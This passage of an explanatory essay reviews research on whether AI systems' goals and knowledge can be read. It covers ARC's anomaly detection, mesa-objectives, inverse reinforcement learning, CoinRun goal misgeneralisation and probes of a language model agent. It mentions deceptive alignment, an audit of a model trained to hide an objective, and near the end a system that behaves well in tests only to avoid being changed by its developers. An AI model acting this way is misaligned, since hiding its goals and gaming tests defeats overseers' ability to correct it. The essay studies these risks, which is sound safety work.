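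Christiano and colleagues suggest a less demanding goal, which is mainly to learn whether what the camera shows has its usual explanation. A chair normally looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because nothing has happened to it. If someone has replaced it with an identical chair, people should hear that the usual explanation is wrong, even if they couldn't understand the right one.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* applies this idea to a model's internal computation. The predictor might ordinarily produce a picture of the diamond through one pattern of internal steps, but produce the same picture through different steps when a plan puts a screen over the lens. A detector that picked up this difference could flag the plan without anyone deciding whether either set of steps is about a diamond. Even someone who thinks content is only an observer's description can accept that a computation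 has internal causes.

The substitute still needs some structure, because the detector relies on mechanisms that many predictions share. If a predictor looked up each prediction in a separate entry of an enormous table, every prediction would have a different cause, and none would be more unusual than the others. The shared mechanisms don't have to stand for parts of the world, so in that respect this requirement is weaker than the structure claim. But someone still has to decide which differences between two computations count as a different mechanism.

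An unusual cause can also be harmless. Suppose 1 plan in 100,000 hides a theft and the detector always flags it, but it also flags 1% of harmless plans. Out of 100,000 plans it flags about 1,000, of which one hides a theft. People could discard all the flagged plans if enough good ones remained, but not if the only plans that would stop a new kind of thief were also unusual. The detector may also miss tampering if the data that defines what is normal already includes unnoticed tampering that works the same way.

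Anomaly detection is no longer central to the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's view of the programme, lists it as optional. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only to hide other aims, and reward hacking, in which it scores well without doing what its makers wanted. But he reports that nobody has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner", though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

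ARC now focuses on estimating how a network will behave from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The post illustrates the approach with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 out of 1,000 random numbers do, ordinary sampling suggests a share of about 52%. An estimator of ARC's kind starts from a default share of one half and corrects it only for the 1,000 numbers already checked, so its estimate stays almost exactly 50%. If the default is wrong, ARC hopes to find the structure that explains why and add it to the estimator. ARC aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it has never done so in a test, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

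Such an estimate requires a mathematical definition of the outcome to avoid. In the vault example, an empty pedestal on the video would be fairly easy to define, but a missing diamond would be much harder. The researcher thinks the most neglected part of ARC's programme is the question of what to align a model to. He also treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as an unsolved technical problem. This is very close to the 2021 problem of the direct translator and the human simulator.

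## Reading a system's goals

People who can't find out everything a system knows might settle for finding out what it is trying to do. But "goal" is as ambiguous as "world model". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it might still look for doors, or it might go to the red objects.

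Suppose the agent goes to the red objects, and an observer says that its goal is to reach red things. This could mean only that the observer's short description predicts the agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal in this sense the agent's *behavioural objective*. It could also mean that the agent has a planner that ranks plans by whether they lead to something red. They call this kind of internal criterion a *mesa-objective*. Or it could mean that part of the agent's world model stands for redness, and that the goal refers to this part.

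| Meaning of "goal" | Weakest claim it needs |
|---|---|
| A compact description that predicts behaviour | None of the three for behaviour already observed. For new situations, the information claim, because the observer also has to know what the agent believes |
| A criterion by which a planner ranks outcomes | The planning claim |
| A pointer to a concept in the system's world model | The structure claim, because the concept has to be a part of the system. Whatever uses the concept need not plan |

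Even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, since we can score it 1 for doing exactly what it does. It has no mesa-objective, because it doesn't search for ways to keep the water in. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-objective to predict behaviour in new situations better than a behavioural objective does, since the system calculates its behaviour from the mesa-objective. But they admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have coherent goals.

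### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an agent's behaviour, assumes that the agent acts optimally, and infers which rewards it could be pursuing. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell first describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include some useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, as Martin points out in a lecture on their method. One way to exclude such answers is to prefer rewards that maximise the difference in value between the agent's actual choice and its next best one.

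A more serious ambiguity arises if the agent may be wrong about its environment. Suppose an observer sees an agent in the ring of five rooms start in room 1, go right through two doors and stop in room 3. The agent doesn't look at the numbers on the walls as it goes. At least two combinations of beliefs and goals explain this trip.

| Order of rooms on the agent's map | Goal | Route from 1 | Route from 2 | Route from 1 with a corrected map |
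|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (correct) | Room 3 | right, right | right | right, right |
| 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 (another building) | Room 5 | right, right | left | left |

An observer could tell these agents apart by watching a trip from room 2. The observer couldn't tell which agent this was, or what it would do if someone corrected its map, after seeing only trips from room 1.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't help here, because it needs the agent's goals in order to recover its beliefs.

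### Agents that may be irrational

The ambiguity gets worse if the agent may also choose badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about people, whose errors are systematic. It describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, meaning any rule, however foolish, that turns a reward function into a policy. For every reward function and every policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

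One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring simple explanations. But consider an agent that always takes the shortest route to room 3.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | Room 3 is good |
| Chooses the worst route | Room 3 is bad |
| Chooses the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the agent in fact makes, 0 for any other |
| Ignores the reward and follows the agent's policy | 0 everywhere |

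The second pair is almost exactly as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The last two are about as simple as any pair can be. Every pair has to contain enough information to calculate the policy, and these two contain hardly anything else. (The third is also the bottle cap's behavioural objective.)

For this agent, the competing accounts are about equally simple. For people, choosing the simplest account favours a wrong one, because a reasonable account of a person has to contain much more information than the person's policy does. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions about which rewards and planners are plausible, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about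 what others want, so they presumably share some such assumptions.

Looking inside a system removes some of this ambiguity. If the ring agent compares routes and the first two pairs both describe how it does so, the difference between them is unimportant, because picking the lowest distance and picking the highest negative distance rank the routes the same way. The last two pairs describe systems that don't compare routes.

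### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal helps to predict what a system does, which is Dennett's test for when to describe a system as having goals. In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves one way. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. They compare the real mouse with a range of imaginary ones, π_β, that choose each move with a probability proportional to exp(βU). Here U is the expected utility of the move, and β measures how consistently the mouse pursues it. The score is

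MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

where a is the move the real mouse makes and n is the number of moves available. This is how much better the goal predicts the mouse than a random guess does.

If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which predicts that same 80%. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. That mouse may dislike cheese, or it may like cheese and misjudge which side the smell comes from.

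MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four, each time using an agent that was optimal for the new region. The agent's score for pursuing that goal fell as the region grew, because reaching a larger region was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score stayed high when the researchers instead let the method search for the goal that best fit the agent's behavior. The agents went to the nearest goal squares, so they appeared to be aiming only for those. An observer who trusted this fit would have inferred a narrower goal than the one each agent was optimal for.

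The score also depends on which variables the observer measures. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions. The measure cannot always separate ends from means. If an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, an agent with a goal for next week scores at least as high for whatever it must bring about tomorrow to achieve that goal.

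*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or internal states. The score's dependence on the choice of variables supports part of this claim. But once an observer has chosen the variables, the score is no more subjective than any other measure of how well a model predicts. The score's bigger weakness is that it covers only situations in which people have observed the system.

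### A known goal in a new environment

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour when its environment changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that uses a causal model of its environment to maximise a utility function the observer knows. The model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions wherever the observer has watched the agent act. They ask whether the observer can rule out even one decision after the environment changes.

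In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of its patients, 40% have good blood pressure, and among these A works for half and B for all. The system must then treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nothing changes for the original 40%, but the other 60% are now in a condition that the system never saw them in. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen.

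| Patients | A works for (model 1) | B works for (model 1) | A works for (model 2) | B works for (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% who already had good blood pressure | half | all | half | all |
| The other 60%, now on the drug | none | two thirds | all | none |
| Everyone | 20% | **80%** | **80%** | 40% |

A system that believes model 1 will choose B, and one that believes model 2 will choose A. Over all the models that fit, B's advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. The lower limit comes from

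P(good pressure, B works) + P(good pressure, A fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

If 90% of the patients already had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the limit would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35. The observer could then be sure the system would choose B. Prediction works here when the new situation consists mostly of familiar cases.

Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range, as Richens and Everitt's theorem would suggest. But if the agent learns that some part of its environment has changed without learning how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

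Uncertainty about the goal widens the range again. Suppose the system has learned its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure for at least 90% of the patients who are well by that measure. B's advantage by the system's own standard could then be anything from −64 to +82 points. If nobody knows how the two notions are related, the observer can infer nothing from behaviour about which treatment the system will prefer.

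### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of a system with the wrong goal comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which was the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to use them for a different goal.

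Counting coins is a poor way to detect this, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time and the ordinary trained agent did only 3.63% better. Even that gain may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it.

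"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" both described the original agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases. They also examined the agent's *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses moves. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no noticeable difference. In the levels with a passable wall, its estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept going.

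Someone who inspected the network and took the critic's estimates to be the agent's goal would therefore have made a wrong prediction. An internal score counts as the system's criterion only if the system uses it to choose what to do. The critic's score shaped the agent's choices during training, but the agent did not use it to choose its actions. Langosco and colleagues state that they haven't demonstrated mesa-optimisation. The agent may have learned to run right without ranking any outcomes, in which case only the behavioural notion of a goal applies to it.

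Behaviour can show whether a system is capable but has the wrong goal or has broken down. In a grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary policy. An agent that kept going to the goal's old location had an estimated 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The estimate was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a single path and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

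### Comparing behaviour with internal evidence

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of evidence in one system. The researchers showed the language model GPT-OSS-20B complete grids as text, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and had it find its way to a goal square. It chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids.

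It also tended to go for keys it didn't need. When a key was necessary to open a door, it always succeeded. When the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent they rewarded only for opening chests. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

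Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and their estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average. The researchers worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

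This is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The real grid explained more of the moves (about 87%) than the reconstructed one did. A mistake can also match a wrong map by luck, especially in an open grid, where several moves are often equally good. Consistent with this, the maps explained 88.4% of mistakes in fairly open grids but only 37.4% in mazes.

The evidence from interventions was weaker still. Changing the activations in a single layer had no effect on the model's moves. Changing them in every layer at once affected the moves, but only at the positions in the text that describe the grid or just before the answer. Editing every layer at the grid positions is close to giving the model a different grid. The study therefore supports the information claim about the model's surroundings but leaves the structure claim open. It also took the goal from the prompt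 and tested what the model believed about its location, so it is better evidence about the model's beliefs than about what it was pursuing.

An audit tests more directly whether a system's goals can be read, because someone already knows what they are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. Several teams of auditors identified the objective, but the team without access to the training data failed. Evidence about how a system was trained may thus be as useful as its behaviour or its activations. Developers normally have that evidence, but they don't normally know that there is a hidden objective to find.

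### What a goal refers to

We can find the criterion a planner uses without knowing what that criterion is about. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In training, the yellow object had always been the line, so the reward could not have favoured one goal over the other.

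*The Pointers Problem* treats this as a general difficulty. People's values mostly depend on variables they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than on the light that reaches their eyes. The problem is to say what corresponds to these variables in the real world or in a different world model. Sometimes nothing does, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy.

The same can be true of a machine. Suppose the agent with the other building's map has the goal of keeping the door between rooms 1 and 3 closed. The ring has no such door. Someone could read this goal perfectly and still not know what the agent will do, because that depends on what the agent mistakes for the door. It might guard the right-hand door of room 1, which leads to room 2. To predict its behaviour, people need to know which part of its model the goal refers to and when that part responds.

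A pointer of this kind doesn't require a planner. The cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues edited may be such a pointer, whether or not that network planned.

*The Pointers Problem* also gives a case in which behaviour can't reveal a goal even if the agent is perfectly rational. A person may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices carry no information about this concern. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives a score of zero for any outcome that a system can't influence, so by that standard the person has no such goal. The difference between having such a goal and having none would matter for an AI system, because the system could start acting on the goal as soon as it gained the means.

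### Predicting what nobody has observed

On the deflationary reading, a system's goal is just whatever description best summarises its behaviour. This works well for behaviour people have already seen. But "it goes to the coin" and "it runs to the right" summarised the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training equally well, so an observer needed some further reason to choose between them when predicting what the agent would do in the next level.

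One reply is that compact descriptions often do generalise. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a reward function succinctly summarises an agent's preferences and remains useful if the agent's situation changes somewhat. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that rewards are usually more succinct and robust than policies. The CoinRun agent supports this up to a point. The description "it runs to the right and avoids obstacles" predicted its behaviour in new levels very well, whereas a list of its moves in every training level would have been no help.

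So compactness is a good reason to prefer a goal to a long list of moves, but a much weaker reason to prefer one short description to another. Neither "yellow" nor "line", for example, is obviously the simpler goal. The shortest description can also be wrong about new cases. Newton's laws compactly summarized the orbits that Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted, but they didn't describe how it went on to predict forces.

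Someone who holds the deflationary reading can still run more tests. Moving the coin shows which description to keep, without anyone having to look inside the network. Testing becomes harder when people can't safely create the most important situations in advance. Suppose a system plans, and behaves well in tests because it predicts that its developers would otherwise change it. The description "It does what its developers want" would then be compact and fit every test. Arghal and colleagues give this possibility as one reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

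If there is no further fact behind the description, an observer has no reason to expect such a system to ever behave differently. Egan's milder view does provide a reason, because it includes a real mechanism that ranks the system's plans. Even if people disagreed about what to call the system's goal, they could look for plans that the mechanism would rank highly but that the system has not yet had a chance to carry out.
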